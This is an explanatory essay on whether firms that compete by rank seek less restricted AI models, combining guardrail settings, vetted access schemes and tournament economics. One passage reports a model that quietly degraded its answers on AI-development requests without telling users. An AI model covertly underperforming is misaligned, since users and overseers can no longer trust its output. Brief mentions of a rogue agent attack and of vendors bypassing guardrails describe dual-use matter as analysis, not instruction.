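# Competition by rank and the demand for less restricted AI models

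## Guardrails, the firms that deploy AI models, and the argument in brief

Most companies that sell an AI service build it on a model they rent or download from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that trains AI models and sells or releases them to others. The model usually comes with guardrails, which are measures that limit what it will do, such as trained refusals, content filters and usage rules. Guardrails prevent some harm but also hinder some ordinary work. A firm may have a reason to want fewer guardrails when firms compete by rank, meaning that the reward goes to whoever finishes ahead, regardless of the size of the lead.

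*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies that run customer chatbots on their websites. The danger in that example is mundane. A customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice. Suppose a large employer wants a single agency to handle all its staff travel. It tries two agencies for a month and will give the whole account to the one whose chatbot settles more enquiries without human help. Both use the same model, and they are running about level. One agency's chatbot turns away many questions about refunds because its guardrails treat them as legal matters. The agency could choose a looser setting, and the chatbot would then answer more enquiries. Most of the answers would be right, but a few travellers would get a confident, wrong account of their rights and lose money.

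### The supply chain

Four parties have a stake in the agency's decision. The provider trains the model. The agency is a downstream firm, a company that builds a product or service on a provider's model. The travellers are its users. Third parties don't use the service but can still be harmed by it, like a hotel left with an empty room because the chatbot wrongly told a guest that cancelling was free.

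Researchers have begun to model the first two links of this chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe a general-purpose developer who brings a technology to performance level α₀ and safety level β₀. A domain specialist then adapts it for a particular use and takes it to α₁ and β₁. The developer keeps a share δ of the finished product's revenue, the specialist keeps 1 − δ, and each pays for its own investment. Performance and safety are separate quantities here, so a firm can invest in one and neglect the other. In the simplest version of the game, which has safety alone, the specialist can only add to the level it inherits, so that version does not cover an agency that lowers safety by loosening a filter.

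Tsoy has one provider serve several competing firms. Each firm's profit is its sales revenue minus its production costs, the fee for the model, its own safety spending and the cost of accidents, which comes through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. The provider's profit is its fee revenue minus the cost of running the model and its own safety spending. In the main version, Tsoy assigns the provider no direct accident costs because the provider does not fully control how firms deploy the model. Neither profit calculation includes damage that leaves the firm's reputation intact and draws no penalty, and the hotel's empty room could easily be such damage.

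One real case involves all four parties. Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which a language model writes the story, and in early 2021 OpenAI was its only supplier of such models. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives Latitude's account of what happened. Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid such material, and Latitude agreed with the decision. Latitude then had to either build its own filters very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which it thought too strict for a genre full of fantasy violence. It rushed out its own filters, which flagged so many innocent stories that even players who accepted the policy had trouble playing. An automatic system also banned some people by mistake. Some of the offending text had come from the AI rather than the players, because Latitude's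 training data and OpenAI's base model both contained unsafe material.

Latitude later changed its main provider and stopped depending on a single one. A rival storytelling service, NovelAI, trains its own models, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* promises users "an unprecedented level of freedom". In this history, a provider's rule reached users through a downstream firm and did that firm some harm. A competitor also advertises looser restrictions as a feature. Nothing here shows that anyone's pay at Latitude depended on rank.

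### Kinds of guardrail and who controls them

The deepest guardrail is in the model itself. During training, the provider teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for unqualified advice or help with misconduct. Each time the model declines is called a refusal. The provider controls this layer. A downstream firm can steer the model with instructions, and sometimes train it further, but it starts from the behaviour the provider gave it. Whoever runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has more control. The download includes the trained refusals, but the person or firm running the model decides what other guardrails to put around it. The headline of CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reflects this concern.

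Filters are separate programs that score a model's inputs or outputs and block those that score too high. The provider and the firm share control of them, and the split varies widely. Google's *Safety settings*, written for developers who build on its Gemini models, lists four levels for categories such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content, from "Block most" down to "Off". The default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is "Off", because Google considers them safe enough without the extra filter. Google also applies a layer that no customer can change. Its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms this layer covers.

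Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, starts from a stricter default. It sets its filters for hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content at a "medium" severity threshold for both users' prompts and the model's answers. Customers can change the thresholds themselves but need approval to turn the filters off, even partly, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. A firm that keeps the default settings therefore gets a different degree of filtering depending on its provider.

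A filter can also lower the quality of an answer without refusing to give one. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable models trigger, a less capable model may answer instead, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Fortune (2026) reported that an early version of this idea, released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, drew protests from researchers and developers within hours. According to the report, the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, a fact disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. A customer who gets a worse answer without notice can hardly tell how much the guardrail has lowered its quality.

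A provider's usage terms bind the firm that deploys its model, whatever the settings technically allow. Google, for example, reminds developers who pick looser filters that their apps must still comply with its Prohibited Use Policy. Such terms have force only to the extent that the provider can notice a breach and is willing to cut a customer off, as Latitude believed in 2021 that OpenAI might. Downstream firms also write their own rules. AI Dungeon now leaves unpublished single-player stories unmoderated but stops the AI from generating content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children.

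Under vetted access, a model's strictness depends on who the customer is. OpenAI runs such a scheme, Daybreak, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, ordinary customers and those approved for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get standard safeguards when they use the model GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, can switch on reduced refusals for the same model. A purchase alone does not guarantee approval. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for the highest one in collaboration with the US government.

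Both companies are much warier of allowing these permissions in products. OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak in anything customer-facing and directs firms that want this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model on a customer's behalf, but as of October 2026 it was not yet reviewing products that customers operate themselves. A security company can therefore get a less restricted model more easily for guarding its own network than for the product it sells against its rivals. This may partly explain why, as TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports, refusals are pushing security vendors towards multi-model designs and open-weight models run on their own machines.

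### What "less restricted" means

A less restricted model is a model, or a setting of a model, with fewer or weaker guardrails than the alternative. It can still have limits. Google's "Off" setting leaves the fixed protections running, and Daybreak Red keeps some safeguards in place. The provider's setting is also a poor guide to how strict the finished product is. Google advises firms that have their own moderation system to disable automatic blocking and apply their own rules to the filter's ratings, so a service with the provider's blocking turned off may be stricter than one that uses the defaults.

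The purpose of loosening a guardrail matters as much as the degree. Google gives the example of video game dialogue, where threats and violence are part of the story. The same lines would be out of place in a homework helper. OpenAI reduces refusals for vetted security staff on tasks such as malware analysis but still blocks credential theft and deploying malware.

Loosening guardrails sometimes only corrects over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, and this hurts nobody. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, the default filters can block legitimate inputs, especially those containing personal information, which for a travel agency might be a passport number. Other loosening raises the chance of harm, such as when the agency's chatbot starts making claims about refund law.

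Loosening a filter often releases harmful text along with the harmless text it had wrongly blocked. Google's basic filter acts on the probability that a text is unsafe, not on how bad the harm would be, so "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up". A firm that moves from "Block some" to "Block few" releases everything the filter had rated as medium probability, both harmless and harmful. Releasing only the harmless part would require a more accurate filter or a narrower permission, and changing the threshold provides neither. Latitude had a similar problem. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* recounts that in August 2021 Latitude announced an arrangement with OpenAI that would bring "fewer incorrect flags". Requests flagged by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models so that the player could carry on. But this applied to every flagged request,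 including those flagged correctly, and from then on only Latitude's own policy applied.

A firm that asks for fewer refusals is not necessarily asking for a more dangerous model. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face wanted a less restricted model to help it stop an attack by a rogue agent built on OpenAI technology. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to analyse the data. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that US limits on cybersecurity work will lead more customers to do the same.

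### The argument in five premises

The claim is that a firm whose rewards depend on rank will choose a less restricted model than it would if its rewards depended only on its own results, and that some of the extra loosening will be harmful. This is narrower than the claim that competition makes AI unsafe. Even a firm with no rivals loses business to pointless refusals and has every reason to fix them, so the comparison is needed to isolate the loosening that rank adds.

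That claim rests on five premises, which must all hold for the same firm at the same time. Research on rewards by rank deals largely with corporate pay, while research on guardrails deals with tests of models. No known field study measures both the pressure of rank and the choice of guardrails, so the link between them is an inference.

1. Firms, or the people who run them, earn their rewards by rank. Pay contracts can establish this for executives, where a bonus depends on how the company did against named peers. For the firm itself the evidence lies in how customers buy, and in particular whether a small lead wins a whole contract. A crowded market does not suffice, since ten firms can compete fiercely and each still earn in proportion to what it sells.

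2. Rewards by rank breed risk-taking and corner-cutting. Risk-taking means choosing a wider spread of possible outcomes. Corner-cutting means gaining performance by breaking a rule or skipping a safeguard, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If bold firms turn out to have large prizes, perhaps bold managers simply seek large prizes out. The studies that help most are therefore experiments that assign the prize, or field studies in which it changed for some outside reason.

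3. Guardrails cost a firm performance, of the kind that decides its rank. The natural test runs one model on the same tasks under stricter and looser guardrails and scores the results as a customer would. Testimony is easier to find: Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that restrictive models hold back security teams in the middle of an incident. Cisco sells security products, though, and a complaint is not a measurement. Guardrails can certainly get into a score. In the independent tests that *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes, the model refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker one. A fair count also has to include what guardrails earn, since customers may prefer a chatbot that does not invent their rights.

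4. Much of the harm falls on others. The damage from an accident divides into a private cost, which the deploying firm pays, and an external harm, which other people bear. Court awards, penalties, insurance terms and lost customers give some measure of the private cost. External harm is harder to find, because nobody sends the firm a bill for it. For the travel agency a good deal turns on whether the misinformed traveller ever complains.

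5. Providers supply what firms demand. Published settings and access tiers establish what a firm can get, and leave open why the provider offers it. It would be more telling to find a provider that relaxed a guardrail after customers complained or left, and equally telling, in the other direction, to find one that held a limit and lost the sale. Open-weight models complicate the matter, because a firm that can run a model on its own machines may not need any provider's consent.

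## How rewards by rank work

Economists call a contest by rank a tournament. The two travel agencies' trial for one employer's account is an example. The standard model comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), which was written to explain pay inside companies. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, though the person's skills have hardly changed. Lazear and Rosen argued that the president's salary is a prize. It need not match what the president produces, because the hope of winning it makes people work harder for years beforehand.

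### The model

Two contestants, j and k, each choose an effort e. (In the original this is investment in skill early in a career, but the mathematics is the same.) Output is effort plus luck:

q = e + ε

The two draws of luck are independent and average zero. Whoever has the larger output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, so the prize gap is W = W₁ − W₂. Effort costs C(e), and each additional unit costs more than the last.

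Contestant j wins if the lead in effort, e_j − e_k, is bigger than the difference in luck, ε_k − ε_j. Write G(x) for the probability that this difference in luck falls below x, and g(x) for its density, which is the rate at which that probability climbs as x increases. Contestant j then expects to end up with

W₂ + W × G(e_j − e_k) − C(e_j)

Taking the rival's effort as given, j adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. A small extra unit raises the chance of winning by g(e_j − e_k), and winning is worth W more than losing, so j stops where W × g(e_j − e_k) equals the marginal cost C′(e_j). The rival faces the same problem and stops at the same place. The lead in effort is therefore zero, and the condition becomes

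W × g(0) = C′(e)

Only the gap between the prizes remains, though their level still affects whether anyone enters. The other term, g(0), measures how likely the two draws of luck are to be almost equal, so that a little more effort would have changed the result.

Suppose effort e costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e. Let the prize gap be 100, and let each contestant's luck follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10. The difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of about 14.1, and its density at zero is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.028. Each contestant's effort is then 100 × 0.028, or about 2.8, at a cost of about 4. One more unit of effort would raise the chance of winning from 50% to nearly 53%, a gain worth about 2.8, which matches the marginal cost. If the standard deviation of each contestant's luck doubles to 20, the density halves to 0.014 and effort halves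 to 1.4.

Less noise means more effort, but only up to a point. With a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives an effort of 14, which would cost each contestant about 100 for an even chance of winning an extra 100. Either contestant would do better by not trying, so the equilibrium disappears. Lazear and Rosen conclude that a contest of this kind needs a good deal of luck to work.

Rewards by rank also draw more effort when the contestants are close. If one contestant in the first example has a head start of 20 units, the relevant density is g(20), about 0.010, instead of g(0). Effort falls to about 1.0 on both sides because working harder is less likely to change who wins. IZA World of Labor's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, a survey of the research, reports something similar in sport, where the average golfer plays worse when a superstar such as Tiger Woods in his prime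 is in the field. So a firm in a market with one leader far ahead may face less of this pressure than a firm that is level with its nearest rival.

People try harder than the formula predicts, by an average of 72% across 30 contest experiments covered by the same survey. In one laboratory experiment, more than 40% of participants were willing to bear a cost to win a prize of $0. The participants were individuals, and a company that has to justify its spending may decide less emotionally, though the people who run it presumably like winning too.

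### Who chooses the prize gap

Much of this effort looks wasted from the contestants' side, because each spends 4 and still wins half the time, as they would if neither had tried. The effort is worthwhile only if someone values the output, as the employer does in Lazear and Rosen's model.

If each unit of output is worth V to the employer, effort should rise until its marginal cost equals V. The employer can achieve this by setting the prize gap at V/g(0). In the example, the gap should be about 71 if V is 2 and about 177 if V is 5. Noisier work requires a wider gap. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in a working-paper version with the same title, explain that when luck matters more, a given investment raises the chance of winning by less, so the stakes have to rise.

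Competition between employers limits the gap between winners' and losers' pay. If one employer sets the gap so wide that contestants overwork, a rival can lure them away with a smaller gap, because they value the effort they save more than the expected pay they lose. The result is efficient, and workers who care only about their average earnings put in the same effort as they would under a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount per unit of output. The tournament's advantage is that the employer only has to see who did better, which is often easier than measuring how much each person produced.

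Nobody does this calculation in a market. The gap between winning and losing the travel account is the profit on the account, which depends mostly on how often the employer's staff travel. That profit has no particular relation to what a slightly better chatbot is worth to them, so the gap could easily be far too large or too small. The customer could change the gap by splitting the account between the agencies or offering a shorter contract, but it would normally make that choice for other reasons, such as a bulk discount. The efficiency result also assumes that output harms no one. If an agency wins by settling more enquiries, some of them wrongly, the model has no term for the harm to the people who made those enquiries.

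### Luck that contestants share

The model so far treats each contestant's luck as separate, but contestants often share some of it. An airline strike during the trial month would fill both agencies' chatbots with awkward questions, and both would settle fewer enquiries. If the agencies earned a fee per settled enquiry, both would earn less through no fault of their own. Their ranking would stay the same, because the shared luck cancels out when one output is subtracted from the other.

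Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey worked out in 1983 when this makes a tournament the better scheme, assuming a risk-neutral employer and workers who dislike risk. With no shared shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament, because a tournament exposes each worker to the rival's luck as well as their own. If the shared shock is variable enough, the tournament is better. With enough contestants, an employer who cannot see the shock but uses a tournament does as well as one who can see it and uses individual contracts, because the average result of a large field reveals the shock.

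Experiments also support this, according to IZA World of Labor's survey, which reports that tournaments draw more effort than piece rates or fixed wages when contestants face common shocks. Company boards seem to follow the same logic with chief executives. Relative performance evaluation means paying a manager or a firm according to how their results compare with those of named peers or an index. In *Exposures to Common Shocks Along Supply Chains and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Wu, Ieong and Thomas (2025) found that companies in industries nearer the centre or the upstream end of the supply network use it more often and base more of the chief executive's pay on it. They interpret this as an effort by boards to filter out shocks that reach the company through its suppliers and customers. If they are right, many boards that pay by comparison are trying to remove luck from pay, and any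 extra rivalry is a side effect.

### Market share, targets and races

A competition can be fierce without being a tournament. Changing the rules of the travel trial is the easiest way to see the difference.

Suppose the employer lets its staff use either agency, and a total profit of 100 is divided in proportion to the enquiries each one settles. This is competition for market share. An agency that settles 51% earns 51 and its rival earns 49. In a tournament, the first would earn 100 and the second nothing. When firms compete for market share, each gains from every additional sale, however far ahead or behind it is.

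Before the results are in, though, paying by rank and paying by output can create much the same incentives. A contestant in the worked example gains about 2.8 in expected prize money for each extra unit of output. A firm with no rival, earning a flat 2.8 per unit, would choose the same effort. This is Lazear and Rosen's equivalence with piece rates again, and it counts against the argument that rank as such makes firms try harder. Rank does so when the prize is large relative to the noise and the contestants are closely matched, but otherwise it may not. The model fixes the amount of luck in advance, so it does not cover how rank affects the choice of risk.

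The employer could instead set a fixed target, promising 100 to any agency that settles a stated number of enquiries. Lazear and Rosen point out that trying to beat a standard can have the same effect on effort as trying to beat an opponent. A target can even be cheaper. If it is set at the output the agency expects to reach, only the agency's own luck affects the result, so the density at zero rises to about 0.040 and a prize of 71 gets the same effort that took 100 in the tournament. Unlike in the tournament, both agencies can win the prize, or neither can, and the rival's choices don't affect an agency's chances. If the rival loosens its chatbot's guardrails and gains 5 units of output, an agency facing a target loses nothing. In the tournament, its chance of winning drops from 50% to about 36% if it does not respond. It would also lose something if the agencies competed for market share.

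In a race, the employer gives the account to the first agency whose chatbot can settle nine enquiries in ten, so the standard is fixed and the time varies. One can model this as a tournament in finishing times. The same condition for effort then applies, but the agencies face different pressures. An agency in a contest with a closing date can use all the time available to improve its product, but in a race its rival might finish during any week it spends testing, and quality above the standard earns nothing.

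### Contracts, rankings and fund flows

The clearest candidates for tournaments between firms are contracts where a buyer scores the proposals and gives all the work to the top bidder.

Such contracts are less like the model than they seem, for two reasons. First, bidders usually name their own price, so a firm with a clearly better product can ask for more and still win, and a larger lead can earn it more money. The model fits best when the buyer fixes the price beforehand or the bids are almost equal. Second, a firm may bid for hundreds of small contracts a year. If it wins 53% of them instead of 50%, it has a slightly better year, much as if it had gained a little market share. Rank strongly affects the firm as a whole only when one contract makes up a large part of its income. The travel account might do that at a small agency but would make little difference to a large one. Nobody seems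 to have counted how many AI-based services firms sell through contests of this kind, so the frequency is a guess.

Rankings that steer customers are a weaker form of reward by rank. A comparison site that lists ten travel agencies in order gives the top one more visitors, perhaps many more. This effect is hard to measure because the top firm may attract more visitors by being the best. Raluca Ursu avoided this problem in a 2018 study by using data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. A higher position brought a hotel more clicks but made no difference to whether people who clicked went on to book. A higher rank therefore helps a firm mainly by getting customers to look at it, and firms below first place also get some of the benefit.

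Investment funds come closer to a tournament. A fund company typically charges a percentage of the money it manages, so new money from investors raises its revenue. In a 1998 study of US equity funds over two decades, Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano found that investors put disproportionately large sums into the funds with the best recent results, but withdrew money from the worst performers at a much lower rate. Moving up the rankings is therefore worth much more near the top than near the bottom. There is still no fixed prize for first place, and the evidence is about fund managers, not firms that deploy chatbots.

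American chicken farming is the clearest example of businesses whose customers pay them by comparison. Poultry companies contract with independent growers to raise their birds and pay each grower partly according to how the results compare with those of other growers. The industry calls this the tournament system. The US Department of Agriculture defines it broadly in the Agricultural Marketing Service's *FAQs for Poultry Grower Payments Systems and Capital Improvement Systems*, as pay based on a grower's "grouping, ranking, or comparison to others". This definition includes schemes where the size of the lead affects pay, which are relative pay but not tournaments in the strict sense. As in Lazear and Rosen's model, the scheme has a designer, in this case the poultry company.

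A federal rule would stop these companies from cutting growers' rates of pay within a tournament. It would also treat variability in pay as excessive when comparisons between growers determine more than 25% of what a company pays the growers at one complex in a year. The government thus thought that comparison put enough pressure on small businesses to justify regulation. The rule was due to take effect on July 1, 2026, but USDA (2026) postponed it to December 31, 2027.

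### Executive pay tied to peers

A chief executive may be in a tournament even if the firm isn't. The figures on this are far better, because US companies have to publish how they pay their top executives. The usual measure is relative total shareholder return, which compares the rise in a company's share price plus dividends with the same figure for other companies. According to Equilar's *Executive Incentive Plans* (2026), this measure appeared in 70.4% of long-term incentive plans for chief executives in the Equilar 500, a group of large US companies. FW Cook's *2024 Top 250 Report* (2024) found a similar share among the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500. Of those that granted performance-based awards, 73% used shareholder return, up from 65% in 2019, and nearly all of them measured it against other companies.

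Most of these awards pay by rank. Colucci (2025), in *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design*, examined performance share awards to chief executives in the S&P 500, 58% of which used relative shareholder return. Where this measure directly set part of the payout, nearly nine in ten companies used their percentile rank. At the median, payment starts at the 25th percentile, reaches its target at the 50th and stops growing at the 80th. Pay therefore rises gradually with rank instead of going entirely to whoever comes first. Some plans add a sharper step. American Express, for example, caps the payout at its target level if the company's return falls below the 67th percentile of its chosen peers.

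Who those peers are matters more for the argument about guardrails, and here the evidence for the first premise is weak. Colucci found that 61% of companies compare themselves with a single index and 37% with a peer group they choose. The most common benchmark is the S&P 500. Overtaking one rival moves a firm up about 5 percentile points in a chosen group of 20, but only a fifth of a point in an index of 500. A chief executive whose bonus depends on the broad index therefore gains almost nothing from beating a direct competitor, unless doing so raises the share price.

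The measure also carries less weight than its popularity suggests, because companies increasingly use it as a modifier, a factor that adjusts a payout already earned on other goals. In FW Cook's illustration, a modifier of 1.2 raises a payout of 120% of target to 144%. A modifier of 0.8 would reduce it to 96%. That difference matters to the executive, but the financial goals determine the payout being adjusted. FW Cook found modifiers at 28% of companies granting performance awards in 2024, up from 17% five years earlier. Cohen, Kohn and Chiu (2025), in *2025 Top 250 Report*, found that relative shareholder return was still spreading and the shift towards modifiers was continuing. However, they also found that more companies than ever require an above-median rank before they pay the target amount, which makes rank matter more.

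*Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) gives the fullest account of how much executive pay depends on relative performance, and calls the practice "widespread in form but limited in substance". In more than 350,000 executive pay contracts at US public companies between 2006 and 2021, it counts about 650,000 absolute goals, such as a set level of earnings per share, and only 77,000 relative ones, or about 10% of the total. This is consistent with the 70% figure, which counts plans with at least one relative measure and comes from very large companies. Of the companies with relative pay in force in 2021, roughly 40% used only an index. Another 25% named specific rivals but tied less than a fifth of the contracts' value to beating them.

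They then fed the contracts into a model of competition among public companies to estimate how the incentives affect the market. In theory, a manager who gains when rivals do badly will cut prices and sell more than profit alone would justify. In the simulation, existing contracts raised output by roughly 0.09% and lowered markups by 0.06%, compared with paying executives only for their own company's results. Giving relative goals much more weight about doubled the gain in total welfare, to around 0.1% a year. These figures are model estimates, not observed price changes, and they don't measure effects on safety. But if pay tied to peers barely moves prices, which executives watch closely, it seems unlikely to change a chatbot's settings much.

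The companies most likely to feel this pressure are those that name close competitors in their pay contracts. Bongioanni and colleagues found that firms tend to give more weight to peers whose products resemble their own. Even these companies nearly always measure performance by three-year shareholder return, so a better chatbot would increase the bonus only if it won enough business to raise the share price. A downstream firm of ordinary size probably feels more pressure from a single large customer running a month's trial.

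## Taking more risk to win

Contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose how hard to work but not how much risk to take. Firms can choose both. A travel agency can spend its trial month fixing its current chatbot, which will raise its score slowly and fairly predictably, or switch to an untried one that might settle far more enquiries or far fewer. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) adds this choice to the model, so that contestants influence both the average and the spread of their output. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risks and make little effort.

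The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. Each contestant spends about 4 on effort for an even chance of an extra 100, so each expects to net about 46 more than the loser's prize. If one of them stops working and raises the standard deviation of its own luck from 10 to 100, its rival gains a lead of 2.8 units, but there is so much noise that the idle contestant still wins 48.9% of the time. It gives up about 1 in expected prize money and saves about 4 in effort costs. The rival has the same option, and if both end up with a standard deviation of 100, effort falls to about 0.28 each, a tenth of what it was.

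Both contestants are then better off, since each clears almost 50. The customer is worse off, because it held the contest to get output and now gets less. A contestant can still gain by widening its spread further and working less, and if nothing limits the spread, effort becomes pointless. Hvide's model assumes that contestants can add risk at no cost, and that every chance of a very good result comes with an equal chance of a very bad one. Real firms face limits on the risk they can take, so effort is unlikely to vanish altogether.

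Hvide suggests that this may partly explain why companies tie executive pay to rivals' results less than economists would expect. Comparing executives with their peers removes the effect of shared luck on pay, but it also gives them a reason to take risks that their peers don't share. *Relative versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decision-Making* makes the related argument that such pay encourages chief executives to make their firms less similar to peer firms. A board that worries about this has a reason to keep the relative part of pay small or, as Hvide proposes, to give the top prize for the most moderate result.

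### Why the laggard gambles

Two contestants who are level and equally hard-working each win half the time, whatever the spread, but the spread matters once one of them falls behind. Suppose one agency is 10 points down halfway through the trial. It wins only if its luck over the rest of the month is more than 10 points better than its rival's. If the difference in luck has a standard deviation of 5, this happens 2.3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 it happens 31% of the time, and with 40 it happens 40% of the time, though the chance never quite reaches half. A wide spread also makes a heavy defeat more likely, but losing by 40 points is no worse for the agency than losing by 1.

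Any increase in the laggard's chance of winning lowers the leader's by the same amount, so the leader would prefer that neither side take risks. But it can control only its own risk. If the laggard's luck has a standard deviation of 20 and the leader takes no risk, the leader wins 69% of the time. If the leader takes as much risk as the laggard, it wins 64% of the time.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, prove that this pattern holds generally when there are two contestants and they can take risk up to a limit without penalty. In the final stage, the leader takes as little risk as possible and the laggard takes as much as possible. With three or more contestants, all of them gamble from the start, because whoever gets ahead can play safe later. The leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough.

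A leader with many rivals may gamble too, because it has to beat whichever rival turns out luckiest. Suppose a leader is 10 points ahead of nine rivals, each with luck that has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the leader plays safe, it beats any one rival 69% of the time but all nine less than 4% of the time. If it gambles as they do, it wins more than 10% of the time. On this theory, a crowded contest therefore produces more gambling than a contest between two.

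### Evidence from mutual funds

Mutual funds are a good place to test these predictions, because researchers can see a fund's returns and calculate its risk from them. Managers' bonuses can favour the top performers, as investors' money does. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a strategy+business article by two researchers in this field, describes a typical scheme. A manager in the top quarter of comparable funds receives a bonus equal to a full base salary, one in the next quarter receives half of that, and one below the median receives no bonus. A manager below the median in July therefore has little to lose from a gamble, unless the losses are bad enough to lead to dismissal.

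Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 growth-oriented funds, using data from 1976 to 1991. They treated each year from 1980 as a separate tournament and sorted the funds into four groups by whether their midyear returns were above or below the median and by how much their volatility changed in the rest of the year. If midyear standing made no difference, each group would hold about a quarter of the funds. Instead, midyear losers tended to raise their volatility more than midyear winners did, and the effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to rankings.

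Monthly returns give only a rough picture of risk, however, because half a year contains just six of them. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. On whether losers raise their risk more than winners, Busse wrote, "If anything, the results indicate the opposite." Busse traced the difference to a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because daily returns are not independent of one another. When good days tend to follow good days, monthly returns vary more than the daily ones would suggest, so a fund can look riskier even though its manager has changed nothing.

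Busse's result is consistent with funds caring about rank. Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, built a model in which managers compete for investors' money and the midyear winners take more risk than the losers. Each manager wants to end up far from the industry average, because the reward for beating it is larger than the penalty for falling short. Managers can hold a risky stock or a safe bond. If two funds hold only the stock and it moves by 10%, a fund that has grown from 100 to 120 gains or loses 12, while one that has shrunk from 100 to 80 gains or loses 8. Winners can therefore move further from the average by holding the stock. Losers stand out by holding the bond, which moves them up the rankings if the stock falls.

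Among the other models that Basak and Makarov review, Goriaev, Palomino and Prat's has the loser taking more risk, while Taylor's sometimes has the winner doing so. A theory that allows either result is hard to refute with data on volatility alone. Basak and Makarov's own model also complicates the argument about guardrails, because if gambling means differing from one's rivals, a laggard in a market full of loosely restricted chatbots might gamble on a strict one and advertise it as trustworthy.

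Chen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the fund studies. They used daily returns from 1999 to 2022, covering 58,419 fund-years, and compared each fund with others of the same style. Leaders were funds in the top fifth at the end of June, and trailers were those in the bottom fifth. In the second half of the year, leaders cut their annualised volatility by 0.421 percentage points more than funds in the middle did, and trailers cut theirs by 0.337 points more. Both differences were small, since the average fund's volatility was 20%.

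Trailers thus took more risk relative to leaders, as Brown and colleagues had found, but the difference was only 0.08 points, which would be easy to miss. They did not gamble in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues' model does not predict the trailers' caution. They suggest that fear of dismissal may explain it.

The leaders' behaviour fits the theory better. Each additional percentage point of lead went with a further cut of about 0.63 points in volatility. Leaders also became more careful later in the year, and by December the typical leader's cut relative to the middle group had roughly doubled, to 0.821 points. In the best current evidence from funds, leaders protect their lead, but the evidence that laggards gamble is weak. A travel agency that is clearly ahead might keep strict guardrails, but one that is behind might also stay cautious if a scandal could put it out of business.

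### Executives and the pay gap

Studies of company executives provide more direct evidence about firms' decisions. In *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, Kini and Williams (2012) examined the contest among senior managers to become the next chief executive. They measured the prize as the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of managers one level below. Companies with larger gaps were riskier. They also spent more on research and development, carried more debt, concentrated on fewer lines of business and invested less in physical assets. The relation between the pay gap and risk also held when Kini and Williams examined financial firms separately.

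They explain this by comparing promotion to a stock option. A vice-president may get the top job if a bold project succeeds, and may remain a vice-president if it fails. The upside is much larger than the downside, so riskier projects are more attractive.

Jeffrey Coles, Zhichuan Li and Albert Wang studied the industry tournament, in which chief executives compete for the best-paid posts in their industry. They measured the prize as the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive in the same industry, or in the same industry and size group. Among large US companies outside finance and utilities, wider gaps were associated with riskier firms and riskier policies.

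Wider gaps also went with better performance. When the gap was one standard deviation wider, Tobin's q was 0.34 higher on average. Tobin's q is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, so for a company with $1 billion of assets, that is about $340 million more in market value. Shareholders may therefore have been happy with the extra risk, though other people may not have been. *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* measures a similar gap at US financial firms from 1992 to 2021. Firms with larger gaps contributed more to systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution will spread to others.

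All these results depend on treating a pay gap as a prize, which it only loosely resembles. A contestant's expected gain depends on the chance of winning as well as the size of the prize. Martijn Cremers and Yaniv Grinstein found that US companies filled 71% of chief executive vacancies from inside between 1993 and 2005. If three equally strong vice-presidents want a job that pays $5 million more than theirs, each has about a 24% chance at that rate, and the prospect is worth about $1.2 million to each. The measured gap would still be $5 million if the board had already chosen an outsider, or the current chief executive were 50 and planned to stay for 15 years.

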